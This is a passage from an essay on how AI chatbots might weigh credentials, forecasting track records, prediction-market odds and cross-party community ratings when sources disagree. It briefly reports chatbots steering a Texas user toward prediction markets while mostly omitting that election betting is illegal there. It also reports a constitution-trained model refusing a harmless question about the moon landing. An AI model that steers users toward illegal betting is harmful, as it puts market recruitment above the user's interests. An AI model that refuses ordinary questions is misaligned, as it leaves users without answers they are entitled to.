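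Even qualified replacements would add less independent support if Kennedy chose them because they agreed with him. The new committee voted 8 to 3 to stop recommending the hepatitis B vaccine for every newborn. The three dissents show that its members did not all think alike, but the eight votes in favour should count for less than eight separate judgements.

A reversal is more credible when the agency identifies what it has learned since its earlier statement. The CDC did this in April 2020, when it tied its new advice on masks to research on people without symptoms. For its 2025 reversal it relied heavily on reviews that were at least four years old. It also cited a large Danish study of aluminium in vaccines, which reported no increased risk of neurodevelopmental disorders, but drew attention to a higher risk of Asperger's syndrome among some of the children in the supplementary tables.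 Such results often arise by chance. If researchers make 20 independent comparisons where no real effect exists, the probability that at least one will look statistically significant at the usual 5% level is:

1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.64

A reader should therefore ask how many comparisons the researchers made and whether another study has found the same effect.

Another warning sign is a factual claim that officials also use to influence behaviour. Adams wanted to save masks for health workers. The CDC alleges on its new page that health agencies denied a link between vaccines and autism "to prevent vaccine hesitancy". If that is true, the old statement deserves less weight as testimony, but the studies behind it are as strong as before. Likewise, Kennedy's known views are a reason to give the new statement less weight as testimony, but they don't change the strength of any evidence behind it. Debra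 Houry, formerly the CDC's chief medical officer, told CIDRAP News that agency scientists had no part in the change. She had resigned three months earlier, so records of who wrote and reviewed the text would be better evidence than her account.

Public trust is a poor substitute for these checks. TechTarget's *As vaccine hesitancy grows, can AI chatbots provide public health info?* reports a survey in which about half of American adults trusted the CDC's advice in 2025, down from 75% in 2022. People may lose trust in an agency because it made mistakes or because someone misled them about it. In a conversation on X reproduced in *@GrokSet* (2026), a user asked Grok whether the CDC was reliable. Grok replied that it had a strong track record but that communication failures during the pandemic had reduced some users' trust. That may be a reasonable summary of the agency's reputation, but it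 doesn't help much in judging a particular page. The CDC publishes both its advice on measles doses and its page on autism under its own name, so a model would need to check who wrote each one, what evidence it cites and whether a court has suspended it.

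## Trusting credentials or trusting track records

The CDC and the American Academy of Pediatrics both have credentials, so when they contradict each other about vaccines, a model can't use credentials alone to decide which to believe. It could instead weight each source by how often it has been right. A retired statistician whose blog has a long record of accurate predictions would then count for more than a university department with a poor record. Goldman thought track records might be a layperson's best evidence of expertise, and Shapira and colleagues found that models already follow a source more often when a prompt describes it as accurate.

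Forethought's *Design Sketches* (2025) outlines how software could compile track records. It would collect the past public statements of a person or organisation, pick out specific claims, and sort them into statements of fact, predictions and promises. A language model would then check the statements of fact against primary sources and the predictions against what happened. Readers could learn, for instance, that someone is reliable on one topic but overpromises on another. Forethought estimates that assessing one person's record would cost between a few cents and hundreds of dollars. According to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*, a startup called Preseen is already trying to score news pundits to decide which of them its forecasting system should use.

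Factual claims are the hardest to score, because somebody has to decide what is true. For controversial subjects, Forethought's best guess is that users should be able to choose the sources they trust. On vaccines and autism, that would bring back the original disagreement. A user who trusted the CDC's new page would see low ratings for the pediatricians, and a user who trusted the pediatricians would see low ratings for the CDC.

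### Calibration and the Brier score

Predictions are easier to score because events usually settle them. A source is calibrated if the things it calls 10% likely happen about 10% of the time, the things it calls 70% likely happen about 70% of the time, and so on. The Brier score measures accuracy more generally. For each event, take the probability p that the source gave and the outcome o, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't:

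Brier score = average of (p − o)²

Lower is better. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25.

Suppose that six of ten events happen. A source that gave each of them a 90% chance scores:

(6 × 0.1² + 4 × 0.9²) ÷ 10 = 0.33

A source that gave each of them a 60% chance scores:

(6 × 0.4² + 4 × 0.6²) ÷ 10 = 0.24

The confident source did worse than someone who answered 50% to every question. The cautious source was perfectly calibrated but did only slightly better than that person, because it could not tell which six events would happen. The ability to tell which events will happen is called discrimination. A source that gave 90% to the six events that happened and 10% to the other four would score 0.01.

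Ten questions are too few to judge a source. If the events are independent and each has a true probability of 60%, the overconfident source scores better whenever eight or more of them happen, which is about 17% of the time. Over 100 such events, the chance that it scores better is less than one in a thousand.

### What Tetlock tested

The best-known evidence against experts comes from the psychologist Philip Tetlock's book *Expert Political Judgment* (2005). He recruited 284 people who commented or advised on politics and economics for a living and collected roughly 82,000 probability estimates from them over nearly two decades. A typical question had three possible outcomes, such as a government losing, keeping or gaining strength at the next election. Participants divided ten points among the outcomes, and Tetlock scored them on calibration and discrimination.

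Slate Star Codex's *Book Review* (2016) points out that a small group of experts did somewhat better than chance. These were mostly "foxes", who drew on many ideas and changed their minds readily, while "hedgehogs", who explained events with one big idea, did worse. People often summarise the result by saying that experts did no better than a chimpanzee throwing darts, which the review notes was just a colourful way to say "random". Collins reports in *Tetlock’s Expert Political Judgment* that simple rules assuming recent trends would continue beat the experts, and that more sophisticated statistical models beat them by a wide margin.

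Tetlock also found two things that matter more for chatbots. Specialists were about as accurate outside their own field as inside it, and experts whom journalists often consulted were more overconfident than their less well-known colleagues. A model that rates expertise by how often newspapers quote someone could therefore favour the wrong experts.

The experts in Tetlock's study clearly beat undergraduates who had read a short briefing, so the study did not show that expertise is worthless. The economist Bryan Caplan, writing for Econlib (2005), added that Tetlock had asked about controversial questions rather than the core findings on which a field agrees. He worried that "crackpots" would use the book to demand equal time for intelligent design. The format also helped the "chimpanzee", or random guessing, because it excluded absurd forecasts such as an economy growing by a million per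 cent. A dentist who explains how fluoride protects enamel is relying on a core finding, but Tetlock's results are a good reason to doubt the same dentist's prediction of how many towns will have stopped fluoridating by 2035.

### Specialists against proven forecasters

Tetlock and Barbara Mellers then led the Good Judgment Project, which competed in a tournament that a US intelligence research agency ran from 2011 to 2015. Thousands of volunteers forecast world events, and each year the project put the most accurate 2% into teams of "superforecasters". A 2015 study by Mellers and colleagues found that superforecasters looking 300 days ahead could tell which events would happen as reliably as ordinary forecasters looking 60 days ahead. Most superforecasters had no professional standing in foreign affairs, so the project is strong evidence that track records can identify good judges who lack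 relevant credentials.

Social scientists did less well when they forecast their own subject. In a tournament that the psychologist Igor Grossmann and many colleagues published in *Nature Human Behaviour* in 2023, teams of researchers predicted monthly changes in life satisfaction, political polarisation, racial bias and other aspects of American society over a year. The 86 teams in the first round and 120 in the second were, on average, no more accurate than simple statistical models or the combined guesses of 802 members of the public. The credential of "social scientist" was too broad to be useful, but teams did better if they had published on the topic they were forecasting. They also did better if they used simple models and started from past data.

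In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, a non-profit, compared specialists with superforecasters in a tournament where 169 participants forecast risks from AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. The institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that the two groups were about equally accurate on the 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025. The tournament rewarded participants for persuading one another, which may have brought the groups' forecasts closer together. On this evidence, a chatbot choosing between a virologist's and a superforecaster's forecast of next year's pandemic risk would have no good reason to prefer either.

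### AI systems against the best human forecasters

AI systems now match the best human forecasters on the kinds of questions used in tournaments. The Forecasting Research Institute's benchmark, ForecastBench, has two types of question. "Dataset" questions are about where a regularly updated figure, such as a share price, will stand on a given date. "Market" questions come from forecasting sites and are more often about one-off events. In the institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?*, the best model, GPT-4.5, had a Brier score of 0.101, against 0.081 for superforecasters (lower is better). The institute's later post, *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters*, projected that models would catch up in November 2026.

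AI models matched superforecasters in July. Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports that the top system, from Cassi AI, and entries from xAI and Google DeepMind were statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters. Cassi's system ranked above them on market questions. In September an AI won the Metaculus Cup, a seasonal contest with hundreds of entrants, for the first time, and other AIs came second and fifth.

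The newest results, from 1 December, are in Wilson (2026), *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, which compares ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best AI bots. The humans led by 0.26 points per question, a difference easily explained by chance (p = 0.935). In the second quarter of 2025 they had led by about 20 points. Four of the ten professionals still beat every individual bot.

These are mostly specialised systems. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* estimates that general models such as ChatGPT and Claude are about six months behind them. That gap is short, but someone asking an ordinary chatbot may not get the forecasting skill reported in headlines.

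Good Judgment, a company that grew out of the Good Judgment Project, sells forecasts. Its *Not So Fast* (2026) objects that ForecastBench last collected superforecasters' predictions in July 2024, from people working mostly alone. In the project's randomised trials, teams had consistently outperformed individuals. The company also asks how much of the AI systems' accuracy comes from market prices, since GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices it was shown.

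In *The Copier Line*, a pseudonymous analysis, Dominus (2026) calculated how well a forecaster would score by submitting the market price unchanged. The scores below are for market questions, on an index where higher is better.

| Forecaster | Index |
|---|---|
| Always answers 50% | 50 |
| ForecastBench's own test models, without the market price | 51.5 |
| The same models, with the market price | 68.1 |
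| Copies the price it was shown | 70.9 |
| Superforecasters | 75.6 |
| Cassi AI's system | 76.6 |

Of 527 entries, 442 did significantly worse than the market price. Cassi's system and the superforecasters came closest to demonstrably beating it, and the superforecasters had also seen the prices. If a model that weights sources by their records counts a market and an AI forecaster as separate sources when one mostly follows the other, it makes the same mistake as counting an agency and a newspaper that reprints its press releases as two opinions.

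### Betting odds in chatbot answers

Some companies already include prediction market odds in their products. These markets sell contracts that pay $1 if an event happens and nothing otherwise, so people often read a price of 70 cents as a 70% chance. In November 2025 Google announced that it would add odds from two such markets, Kalshi and Polymarket, to Google Finance. *Google Finance adds AI features for research, earnings and more* (Dunnette, 2025) suggests asking "What will GDP growth be for 2025?" and promises "the wisdom of the crowds". In July 2026 ChatGPT began to show Kalshi's odds on World Cup matches. *OpenAI is showing Kalshi's World Cup odds inside ChatGPT* (Dina, 2026) reports that the odds carried a "Source: Kalshi" label but no links, and that users could not place bets.

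Chatbots also refer users to these markets on their own. Prem and Kshirsagar (2026), in *Do chatbots help Texans bet on elections?*, told five chatbots that they lived in Austin and wanted to bet $100 on the Texas Senate race, and asked for the odds and a place to bet. The question named no company, but in 48 of 50 runs the chatbot directed them to a prediction market. Google, Perplexity and Grok have data partnerships with Kalshi and Polymarket. These partnerships can't fully explain the result, because Claude is not among the three and, with only two exceptions across all the chatbots, it must have directed them to a prediction market in at least eight of its ten runs.

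Texas law makes betting on elections a misdemeanour, though it is disputed whether federal law overrides the ban. All the chatbots mentioned the ban when asked directly whether election betting was legal, but when asked for odds, they mentioned it in fewer than half of their replies. A chatbot that relies on a market for a probability can end up recruiting customers for that market, a conflict of interest that a health agency's website doesn't usually have.

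The odds are informative, but their meaning varies with the subject. Le (2026), in *Decomposing Crowd Wisdom*, examined 353 million trades on Kalshi and Polymarket. Political prices were too close to 50%, particularly long before the result. For Kalshi's political contracts between two days and a week from resolution, Le's estimate converts a price into a probability by raising its odds to the power of 1.83. A 70-cent contract has odds of 0.7 ÷ 0.3, or about 2.33 to 1, so the corrected odds are:

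2.33 to the power of 1.83 ≈ 4.7

That is a probability between 82% and 83%. Weather contracts tended to err in the other direction shortly before they resolved. Across all Kalshi contracts, a price of 75 cents corresponded to about an 89% chance in politics and a 69% chance in weather. A chatbot that reported both as "75%" would be showing its user the same number for events with different chances of happening.

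Very low prices also need careful interpretation. *The Favorite–Longshot Bias in Prediction Markets* (Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe, 2026) examined 588 million trades on Polymarket. Overall, purchases below 10 cents lost about 19 cents per dollar, which suggests that people overpaid for unlikely outcomes. But when the researchers grouped related contracts by event and gave each event equal weight, the same purchases gained about 4 cents per dollar. It would therefore be hard to give a chatbot a single correction that worked for every long shot.

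### How easily someone can move a price

A market's record is also less useful if somebody can manipulate its price. In *How manipulable are prediction markets?*, Rasooly and Rozzi (2025) tested this on 817 markets on Manifold, where winnings in the main experiment went to charity. They randomly raised each market's price by 5 percentage points, lowered it by 5, or left it alone. Other traders partly reversed the changes, mostly in the first week, but the effects were still visible 60 days later. Markets with more traders, more activity, or a matching market on another site were harder to manipulate. A smaller follow-up with a currency that traders could exchange for dollars had broadly similar results.

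The pricing rule on these markets explains why thin ones are vulnerable. An automated dealer holds a reserve of "yes" shares, y, and "no" shares, n, and sets the price of "yes" at:

n ÷ (n + y)

When someone buys "yes" shares, the dealer's stock of "no" shares (n) rises and its stock of "yes" shares (y) falls, while the product of the two stays the same. If the dealer holds 100 of each, the price is 50%, and spending 10.55 units of currency moves it to 55%. If the dealer holds 10,000 of each, the same move costs 1,055 units. In a small market on whether a town's residents will vote to end fluoridation, a campaigner could therefore shift the price with a small sum, and a chatbot that quoted the market would repeat the shifted price to every resident who asked.

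### Questions without a score

Most questions people ask chatbots are never clearly resolved. Astral Codex Ten's *Suggest Questions For The 2027 ACX/Metaculus Prediction Contest* (2026) asks for questions that will have an objective answer by the end of the year and a source that settles it. A question about whether NASA's data will rank 2027 as the warmest year on record would qualify, but one about whether 0.7 milligrams of fluoride per litre lowers a child's IQ would not, since researchers may still be arguing about it in 2040.

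Causal questions are also difficult because if a town stops fluoridating and its children have more cavities five years later, nobody can observe how many they would have had otherwise. Forecasters can still say what they expect if the town stops, but even a correct forecast may not reveal the cause, because towns that stop might also be losing their dentists. When the Forecasting Research Institute tested AI systems on "if" questions in about 2025, the systems did significantly worse than on ordinary ones. The experts Astral Codex Ten consulted a year later thought AI systems were still behind top superforecasters.

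The moral part of the council's decision can't be scored either, since no event could ever show how much the residents' objections should count.

A source can also build a good record by choosing easy questions. Suppose one forecaster makes 100 predictions at 95% and 95 come true, while another makes 100 at 60% and 60 come true. Both are perfectly calibrated, but the first has a better Brier score, about 0.05 compared with 0.24. ForecastBench adjusts for this by subtracting the score that the market price would have earned on the same question. On 57 resolved market questions, the superforecasters scored 0.0830 and the market 0.1003, so their adjusted score was −0.0173. But the adjustment requires a market on the same question, and the questions people most want answered may not have one. Even among ForecastBench's market questions, about half had prices within 5 points of 0% or 100%.

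Good forecasters also depend on the institutions they are supposed to replace. ForecastBench takes some of its dataset questions from FRED, the economic database of the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), whose author has worked with Preseen, reports that the company's system read Ethiopian election results in Amharic from the National Election Board's documents for one Metaculus question. In such cases, an official body supplies the evidence and often announces the answer. If a government published false unemployment figures, forecasters would score best by predicting the false figures.

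### Scoring the institutions

A defender of credentials can accept all this and reply that institutions should have scores too. Many already make predictions that others could grade. Central banks forecast inflation, weather services forecast rain, and health agencies project flu hospitalizations. Forethought also suggests tracking which features of a study, such as its methods or its researchers, make its results more likely to replicate. A good record would then be a better reason to defer to an institution than its name, and a class critic would have something more specific to dispute than the social background of its staff.

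Such scores would change how institutions behave, sometimes for the worse. An agency that expected to be graded might stop issuing forecasts, or issue only obvious ones. An association that used slogans such as "safe and effective" instead of probabilities would have no Brier score, though a model could count that against it. Records also go out of date when new people take over, as the CDC's recent history shows, so a score from 2019 may be a poor guide to the reliability of a page written in 2025.

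Judging sources by their track records would still require someone to choose the questions. A scorekeeper who asked only about cavities would reward the dental associations and never test the claims of people who worry about fluoride's effect on IQ. Superforecasters have also become a credentialed group, with a company that sells their judgement, although anyone with enough free time can try to earn the credential.

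For a resident, the practical version of the proposal is an answer that gives both the credential and the record where a record exists. In this invented example, the health department and its figures are imaginary:

> The county health department, whose dentists examine local children every year, expects tooth decay among five-year-olds to rise by 5% to 15% if your town stops fluoridating. It has given 14 similar forecasts an 80% chance of being right, and 9 of them were. I found no scored forecasts from the groups opposing fluoridation. Nobody has a track record on whether fluoride at your town's level affects IQ, so on that question you can only compare the studies.

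A well-calibrated department would have been right about 11 times out of 14. Nine is a little low, but a department that was right 80% of the time would still get nine or fewer right in about one in eight sets of 14 forecasts. The resident should therefore mentally widen the range slightly and keep listening to the dentists.

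## Community ratings and cross-party agreement as the default authority

A chatbot could also favour claims that people who usually disagree both accept. Unlike a track record, this kind of agreement doesn't need an event to settle the question, so it could apply to whether a town's residents should have to consent to fluoridation as well as to how fluoridation affects their children's teeth. Ranking statements by this kind of agreement instead of total approval is known as bridging. Its largest test so far is Community Notes, the system X uses to attach corrections to misleading posts.

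### How Community Notes chooses a note

Volunteers write short notes about posts they consider misleading, and other volunteers rate the notes as helpful, somewhat helpful or not helpful. When Twitter (now X) began piloting this system as Birdwatch in January 2021, it selected notes by their overall share of helpful ratings, and an early version required 84%. Volunteers tended to approve of notes by people on their own political side, so a large enough side could get the notes it favored published.

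Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues (2022), in *Birdwatch*, described a replacement that predicts how each volunteer will rate each note:

predicted rating = overall mean + rater's leniency + note's helpfulness + (rater's viewpoint × note's viewpoint)

A helpful rating counts as 1 and an unhelpful one as 0. The software finds the viewpoint numbers that best reproduce past ratings. These numbers closely match political ideology, although nobody labels the raters as left-wing or right-wing. If a rater's and a note's viewpoint numbers have the same sign, the last term raises the predicted rating. X uses only the note's helpfulness term to decide whether to show the note to everyone.

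In this invented example, the overall mean is 0.4, every rater's leniency is 0, and raters' viewpoints are −1 on the left and +1 on the right. Two notes each get ten ratings, all helpful. The first note's raters are all on the left, while the second note has five raters from each side. For both notes, the last two terms have to add about 0.6 to the mean to reach 1.

For the first note, the viewpoint term can do most of the work:

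0.4 + 0 + 0.1 + (−1 × −0.5) = 1

The software settles on this split because it penalises large values, and the penalty on helpfulness is five times as heavy as the one on viewpoint. The same trick fails for the second note, since any viewpoint that raised the predictions for the left would lower them for the right. Helpfulness has to supply nearly all of the 0.6:

0.4 + 0 + 0.6 + (±1 × 0) = 1

In the 2022 version, X showed notes with a helpfulness score of at least 0.40, so the second note would appear and the first would not, even though every rater approved of both.

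X still uses this method but has added rules around it. According to its March 2025 documentation, X holds back every note for at least 30 minutes to collect more ratings, and some for up to 180 minutes if another model predicts that they will lose their helpful status. *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (Miller, Baxter and colleagues, 2026), written by the team that runs the system, reports that in practice a note also needs about ten ratings. Meta, which has replaced paid fact-checking in the United States with its own notes, started with X's algorithm but now measures helpfulness and consensus separately, according to the Oversight Board's *Community Notes PAO Request* (2025).

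### Usually accurate, rarely shown

Twitter tested the change on its users in December 2021. People who saw notes chosen by bridging were 41% less likely to agree with a misleading tweet than people who saw no note. The figure was 22% for notes chosen by the 84% rule. Bridging notes were also rated more helpful than those chosen by simpler methods, by about 10 percentage points among Republicans and 3 among Democrats. But in a later survey, nearly 80% of Democrats and only about half of Republicans found the selected notes helpful.

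The notes on COVID-19 vaccines, at least, seem to be accurate. Miller and colleagues cite a study in the medical journal *JAMA* that found 97% of those it examined entirely accurate. But most notes never reach the public. *From Birdwatch to Community Notes, from Twitter to X* (Mohammadi, Chinichian and colleagues, 2026) reports that X showed 8.3% of the about 1.6 million notes from the first four years. Only 13.55% of the posts with a proposed note displayed one. Donald Trump's post of his police mugshot in August 2023 attracted 90 notes, more than any other post, and X showed none of them.

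The notes that do appear are often late, by 26 hours on average. In Twitter's own experiment, people who saw a note were 25% to 34% less likely to like or retweet the post, and a later study found that reposts fell by 46% once a note was attached. By then, most of the damage may be done. One estimate in Mohammadi and colleagues' review is that a post has reached about 80% of its audience before its note arrives. If reposts follow the same timing, the note prevents only about a tenth of them:

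0.20 × 0.46 ≈ 0.09

Studies also disagree about the overall effect. One research team first reported that notes reduced the spread of misleading posts by 61% but later found no effect on engagement with misinformation.

### What the crowd knows and where it looks

*Scaling up fact-checking using the wisdom of crowds* (2021), by Allen, Arechar and colleagues, provides the best reason to trust ordinary raters. Three professional fact-checkers researched each of 207 articles that Facebook's algorithms had flagged for checking, while 1,128 Americans judged only the headlines and opening sentences. The average rating of a small group with equal numbers of Democrats and Republicans agreed with the fact-checkers about as well as the fact-checkers agreed with one another.

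The result is impressive for people who had read so little. But the study used the fact-checkers as its standard, so it cannot show whether the crowd would be right when the fact-checkers were wrong. It also averaged the ratings of a balanced group rather than requiring approval from both sides.

Community Notes may depend on professionals more directly. In *Can Community Notes Replace Professional Fact-Checkers?*, Borenstein, Warren and colleagues (2025) sorted the sources in 664,000 English notes and found that at least 5% linked to a fact-checking organisation, about four times an earlier estimate. The share was 7% among notes that raters found helpful and 1% among those they found unhelpful. Notes about conspiracy theories and other broad narratives were about twice as likely as other notes to include such a link. A volunteer can correct a mislabelled photograph by finding the original,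 but disproving a theory about a secret vaccine programme takes much longer.

The researchers conclude that high-quality notes require professional fact-checking. Their figures support a weaker claim, since 93% of the helpful notes did not link to a fact-checker. Some note writers may have found their evidence through a fact-check and linked to the original source, but others may have just looked up an election result. Researchers could test whether notes depend on fact-checking by comparing notes on similar claims that fact-checkers had and had not already investigated.

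### Notes written by AI

Since September 2025, X has let approved AI programs propose notes, while people continue to rate them. For *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, Li and Bakker (2026) ran one such program for three months and used 108,169 ratings to compare its 1,614 notes with 1,332 that people had written about the same posts. On a scale from 0 to 1, raters in the political centre scored the AI notes about 0.10 higher than the human ones, and the gap was similar among left-leaning raters. Among right-leaning raters the estimated gap was about 0.01, so the claim that AI notes did better across the spectrum depends mostly on left-leaning and centrist raters.

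X nevertheless showed 13% of the AI notes and 18% of the human ones. The gap is partly due to timing. The AI program could write about a post only after enough users had flagged it, and on posts with both kinds of note, people had usually written first. Earlier notes collect more ratings, and the algorithm scores notes with few ratings cautiously. When Li and Bakker recalculated the scores using only people who had rated every note on a post, the AI notes scored slightly higher than the human ones.

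The AI program's advantage was larger on health and conspiracy theories than on most other subjects, and almost disappeared on posts about AI-generated content. Li and Bakker think the program did best where well-established authoritative sources exist. If so, its cross-party success depended partly on credentialed institutions, whose findings it could state in language that fewer people disliked.

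By June 2026, X's own AI writer was producing 52% of the notes shown. It uses two customised Grok models. X trained one on what raters previously found helpful, so approval across viewpoints, which those raters' scores help determine, is already a training target for a language model. The other discards drafts that are unlikely to win approval, and a separate program deletes proposed notes whose early ratings look bad, sometimes after only three ratings. This saves volunteers' time, but it also trains the AI writer to avoid corrections that one side will reject, whether or not they are true.

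### From posts to chatbot defaults

Researchers have tried using cross-group approval to choose a chatbot's rules, to draft its statements and to grade its finished answers.

Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, worked on the rules. For Huang, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *Collective Constitutional AI*, 1,002 American adults proposed principles for a chatbot and voted on one another's proposals. Software sorted the participants into two groups according to their votes. It then scored each statement by multiplying the groups' rates of agreement:

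score = share agreeing in group A × share agreeing in group B

The effective cut-off was 0.723. If everyone in one group and 72% of the other agreed with a statement, it scored 0.72 and just missed the cut-off. If 86% of each group agreed, it scored 0.74 and was included, although average agreement across the two groups was 86% in both cases.

The researchers used the chosen statements to train one model and Anthropic's 2023 constitution to train another, keeping everything else the same. The two models did equally well on mathematics and language tests, and the publicly guided model showed less social bias in all nine categories tested. Neither model reflected left-wing or right-wing views more than the other model did. When asked whether the moon landing was faked, the model trained on Anthropic's constitution refused to answer, while the publicly guided model explained why scientists think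 the landing was real.

A process that gave experts no special role thus produced a model that appears to rely more on scientific consensus. This counts against the view that a professional class is to blame for such reliance, although the moon landing is an easy case. The participants also asked for answers that were "as unbiased and objective as possible", but that doesn't settle which source a model should trust when the CDC and the pediatricians disagree. The sample excluded people who knew nothing about generative AI, and the researchers could not directly measure how closely either model followed its rules.

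*AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, 2024) tested Google DeepMind's "Habermas Machine" in a study with 5,734 participants in Britain. Members of a small group each wrote an opinion on a political question. One model drafted possible group statements, and another predicted how each member would rank them. The group saw the statement with the most predicted support, criticised it and received a revised version. Participants preferred the machine's statements to those of human mediators 56% of the time, and their opinions often moved closer together.

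The method only modestly outperforms human mediators, and it finds wording that a particular group can accept after its members have explained their views. A resident who asks a chatbot about fluoride has not exchanged views with her neighbours. Lazar and Manuali (2024), in *Using LLMs to Enhance Democracy*, object more generally to using language models in formal decisions. They argue that where people have conflicting interests and unequal power, a well-drafted statement cannot replace the value of a fair and transparent procedure. They are more hopeful about models that help people to inform themselves and argue in public. On this view, a bridging answer could be useful reading before the council meets, but the council should still vote.

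Grading finished answers comes closest to setting a default. The balanced-approval measure of Stray and colleagues needs only people's positions on an issue and their ratings of each answer, so a developer could use it as a test or as a training target. Participants' fairness ratings for balanced answers and for answers that took their own side differed by an average of 2 percentage points or less. People may consider an answer fair even when they would have enjoyed a partisan one more.

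Human ratings are slow and expensive to collect, so Stray and colleagues suggest building artificial survey respondents and checking them against their human data. *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training* (2026) instead proposes a judge model that compares each answer with one left-leaning and one right-leaning text and gives the most credit to answers at the midpoint. Unhelpful answers get no credit, so a model can't score well by refusing. But the midpoint between two machine-written texts may be an answer that neither side likes. Simulated raters have a similar weakness, because models have imitated small groups of survey respondents poorly.

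### When agreement and truth come apart

A false belief that both parties share passes a bridging test easily. Many parents across the political spectrum think sugar makes children hyperactive, although controlled trials have mostly found no such effect. Both sides might approve of a note that repeated this belief and be annoyed by one that corrected it. Wojcik and colleagues acknowledge that large groups may approve of misleading notes that fit what they already believe, but their formula guards against this only when the belief divides the two sides.

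True claims that one side rejects are a more common problem. Suppose that ten people on the left and ten on the right rate an accurate note about vaccines, with the same numbers as before. Everyone on the left finds it helpful, but only half of the right does. The formula then explains the ratings like this:

left: 0.4 + 0 + 0.35 + (−1 × −0.25) = 1
right: 0.4 + 0 + 0.35 + (1 × −0.25) = 0.5

The note's helpfulness score is 0.35, below the 0.40 threshold, so X would not have shown it even though 75% of the raters approved of it. Similar failures seem to be common. Mohammadi and colleagues cite a report that 74% of accurate notes about the 2024 American election never appeared, and other research that traces such failures to how the algorithm handles polarising subjects.

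This is not necessarily a mistake, because the designers deliberately chose to miss good notes rather than publish bad ones, and a missing note leaves the reader no worse off than before. But a chatbot has to say something when asked. If its training rewarded only claims that both sides accept, it might leave out the evidence that vaccines do not cause autism, and a worried parent could take the omission to mean that nobody knows.

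Bridging also lets an organised group block a correction. Columbia Journalism Review's *As tech companies further embrace community notes* describes a Telegram channel that asked its more than 160,000 subscribers to rate a note about Jacqueline Kennedy as unhelpful. The note had already appeared on X, but it lost its helpful status after about a day. The Tow Center, a journalism research group, found at least twenty similar appeals by that channel and another. A chatbot developer could avoid much of this by paying randomly selected people to grade answers instead of using volunteers.

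### People the axis leaves out

The original Community Notes formula places every rater on a single dimension. When Wojcik and colleagues added a second dimension, their prediction error fell only from 0.076 to 0.073, so they left it out. But a small average improvement can hide a large improvement for a small group. Suppose a tenth of the raters on each side are deaf and object to a note about cochlear implants that everyone else likes. Approval is 90% on both sides, the note's helpfulness score is about 0.5, and the note is shown even though every deaf rater objects to it.

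The public constitution has the same gap. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) objects that it amounts to a kind of majority rule. This overstates the problem for a minority that forms one of the two opinion groups, because multiplying the groups' scores gives that minority something close to a veto. But the objection applies to a minority spread across both groups. If 5% of each group rejects a principle, the principle still scores 0.95 × 0.95, or about 0.90.

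Dividing people differently for each question would help. In Stray and colleagues' data, opinions about labour unions and the death penalty had little to do with the main liberal–conservative divide, so sorting people by party would have put many of them in the wrong group. Trust in health agencies may not follow party lines either.

Another approach is to offer several statements instead of seeking one that suits everyone. Lazar and Manuali describe Generative Social Choice, a project in which GPT-4 writes a short list of statements and the selection rule guarantees that a sufficiently large group with similar views is not ignored. In a test on abortion policy, 84% of participants thought their assigned statement captured their view excellently or exceptionally. A chatbot could present several such statements to a resident who asked about consent, but this would be a poor way to answer a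 factual question such as how much fluoride is in the water.

People who dissent often can also lose their influence altogether. In the original system, a rater's votes counted in the final calculation only if at least 66% of their eligible early ratings had matched the provisional result. This rule removed careless and malicious raters, but it would also have removed someone who was regularly right when the crowd was wrong. This rule and another about the quality of raters' own notes together excluded about half of all raters and ratings.

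### Raters who trust institutions

Community ratings let people without credentials judge notes, but raters bring their own habits of trust. According to research that Mohammadi and colleagues review, a note with a source is 2.33 times as likely to achieve helpful status, while a source that people consider politically biased lowers the note's chances. Notes most often cite X itself, Wikipedia and YouTube, so the pattern is closer to deference to whichever sources both camps tolerate than to simple loyalty to official bodies.

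That could be a reasonable compromise when institutions have earned their reputations, but it works badly when people's trust in an institution stops matching its reliability. If one party stopped trusting a health agency because of a false rumour, notes that cited the agency would become harder to publish, even though its evidence hadn't changed. If the agency's new leaders then changed its advice to please that party, the other might stop trusting it too. A bridging system would treat both losses of trust the same way, whether or not the agency deserved them.

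A defender of bridging can reply that bridging should decide only how an answer is framed, with the facts left to evidence. This fits the strongest results, since the Habermas Machine and the balanced-approval study both dealt mainly with disputes about policy and values. For example, a developer could ask residents who trust the health agencies and residents who distrust them to compare the constructed answer's "some residents also object on principle" with "fluoridation gives everyone a substance that some would refuse if asked". If both groups preferred the second, the developer would have a good reason to use it that didn't depend on any institution's authority.

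The sentence about IQ needs a different test, because residents could say whether they understood it and whether it insulted them, but their approval would add nothing to the evidence about 0.7 milligrams per litre. It is harder to separate what residents can judge from what needs evidence when an answer has room for only some of the facts. Supporters of fluoridation might want to leave out the shrinking dental benefit, and opponents might want to leave out the doses in the IQ studies. An answer that omitted both could please everyone but give the council very little useful information. A developer who used bridging would therefore have to decide which facts are essential first, by some other method, and let the raters choose only among answers that included them.

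## Fact-checkers and misinformation researchers in safety training

A developer deciding which facts an answer must include could rely on professional fact-checkers and misinformation researchers. Fact-checking organisations such as PolitiFact and Snopes publish verdicts on single claims, companies such as NewsGuard rate whole news sites, and academics study how false claims spread. Critics on the right often treat them all as parts of a "Censorship-Industrial Complex", a phrase the journalist Matt Taibbi used before a House subcommittee in 2023, according to The New Republic's *Ten Years After “Post-Truth,” Fact-Checking Is “Censorship”*. Some of these critics suspect that the same people now influence what chatbots may say.

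### How a verdict could reach a model

Researchers have turned some fact-checkers' verdicts into training data. *"Liar, Liar Pants on Fire"* (Wang, 2017) introduced LIAR, a dataset of 12,836 statements that PolitiFact had rated on a six-step scale from "true" to "pants on fire". A model trained on LIAR learns one organisation's judgements directly.

Two other well-known datasets do not depend on fact-checking organisations. For *FEVER* (2018), by Thorne, Vlachos and colleagues, annotators turned Wikipedia sentences into 185,445 claims and marked whether Wikipedia supported, refuted or did not settle each one. Lin, Hilton and Evans wrote the 817 questions in *TruthfulQA* (2021) themselves, to test whether models repeat popular misconceptions.

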